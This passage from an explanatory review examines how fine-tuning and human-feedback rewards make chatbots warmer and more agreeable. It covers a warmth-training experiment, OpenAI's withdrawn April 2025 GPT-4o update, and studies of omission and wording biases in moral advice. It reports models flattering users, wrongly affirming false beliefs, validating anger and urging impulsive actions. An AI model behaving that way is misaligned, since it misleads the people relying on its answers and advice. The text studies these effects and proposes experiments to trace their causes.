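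The cold control also largely rules out the possibility that GPT-4o lost facts when it rewrote the replies, and so trained the models to be less accurate. According to the preprint, the team produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact lost in the first rewrite would therefore be missing from both sets, yet only the warm models got consistently worse.

Warmth alone may not have caused the damage. The instructions were to validate the user's feelings as well as to be friendly, and a model trained to validate feelings may start to validate beliefs too. Isley and colleagues found that models could reword a finished answer to be more receptive with hardly any effect on which side they favoured. It therefore seems possible to change a model's style without changing its judgement, but training a model on examples of warmth doesn't guarantee this.

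Ibrahim and colleagues mostly tested the models on questions with known answers, but they mention early evidence that the warm models were also more likely to wrongly affirm users who asked for personal advice. If that result holds up, changing only a chatbot's tone may also change its moral verdicts.

The experiment shows that training on warm example answers can make a model warmer and more agreeable without further preference training. The team gives two possible reasons why warmth and agreement go together. People often soften the truth to be kind, and models may learn this from their writing, or raters may reward warmth over accuracy. The experiment doesn't show which is right, because all five models had already been trained on both human writing and human ratings. Giving three of the models standing instructions to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so some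 of the association existed before the warmth training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of human feedback affecting a chatbot in public use was an accident. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone who wrote in anger about a colleague could therefore receive approval for a plan they would later regret.

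Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers had noticed that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

A made-up example shows how a modest new signal could have a large effect. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering reply 0.3 points less than a frank one, and β is 0.1. Ideal training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−3), which lowers its share from 50% to about 5%. Suppose a signal from the buttons is then added that gives flattery 0.5 points more, while the main reward stays the same. Flattery now scores 0.2 points higher in total, so training multiplies its original odds by exp(2) instead,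 and its share rises to 88%.

OpenAI knows more about its own training than any outsider, and its account is more credible because it admits a mistake. But the company wrote the explanation after the fact, had changed several things at once, and has not published a comparison of the model with and without the new signal from the buttons. The episode is good evidence that a change in post-training can quickly make a chatbot more approving, but weaker evidence that the buttons were the main reason.

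OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would refine both its core training techniques and the model's system prompts to reduce flattery. If a later version sounds less flattering, outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

### Biases in moral decisions

The other less controlled case is about verdicts. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) had models make decisions in moral dilemmas or advise people on them. Their first study, described in an earlier version titled *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas.

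PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. The models' choices, unlike people's, also depended on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given choice in the question. Both patterns appeared across different models, prompts and kinds of dilemma.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably arise from that fine-tuning. This is closer to a causal test than a comparison of finished chatbots. But chatbot fine-tuning includes both SFT on example answers and preference training on ratings, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible. Base models are also less reliable at answering a question in the requested form, and random answers would make any bias they have look smaller.

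If tuning does cause the bias towards one word, it doesn't cause the same bias in every model. In Huang's later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna had quite different biases. Tuning by different companies may therefore make models disagree more in some ways, as well as making them more alike in others.

An omission bias could also affect advice about everyday decisions. In van Nuenen's study of relationship advice, the four models were less in favour of leaving a partner than the top human comments were. This fits a preference for inaction, but the forum's bluntness could also explain the gap, so the result does not confirm an omission bias.

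### Praise and criticism across the stages of training

None of these experiments tracked a single model's praise and criticism of everyday actions throughout its training. *Value Drifts* comes closest in design, but it tracked positions on public issues. The studies of warmth and politeness began with models that had already finished their training. These experiments therefore don't show whether "That's great!" first becomes common when a model learns to imitate example answers or when it is trained on raters' choices between its replies.

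The materials for such an experiment exist. Tülu 3's developers have published the model at successive stages of training, and Peterson's list has 108 actions with their reversals. The main difficulty is that base models may not reply to "I've decided to leave my partner" at all. A researcher could instead write a warm, a neutral and a critical reply to each message and measure the probability that each version of the model assigns to each reply. No model judge would then have to sort the answers.

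To explain why models from different companies are alike, the researcher would need more than one series of models. Two base models, two sets of example answers and two sets of preferences make eight combinations. If models with the same example answers praise the same actions, whatever their base model and preferences, SFT data would be the most likely cause of a shared moral tone. If models with the same preferences become more alike only in the last stage, the raters would be the suspected cause. Scoring verdict, engagement and warmth separately would be useful, because DPO on the family questions made a model much more likely to take sides but did not determine which side it took.
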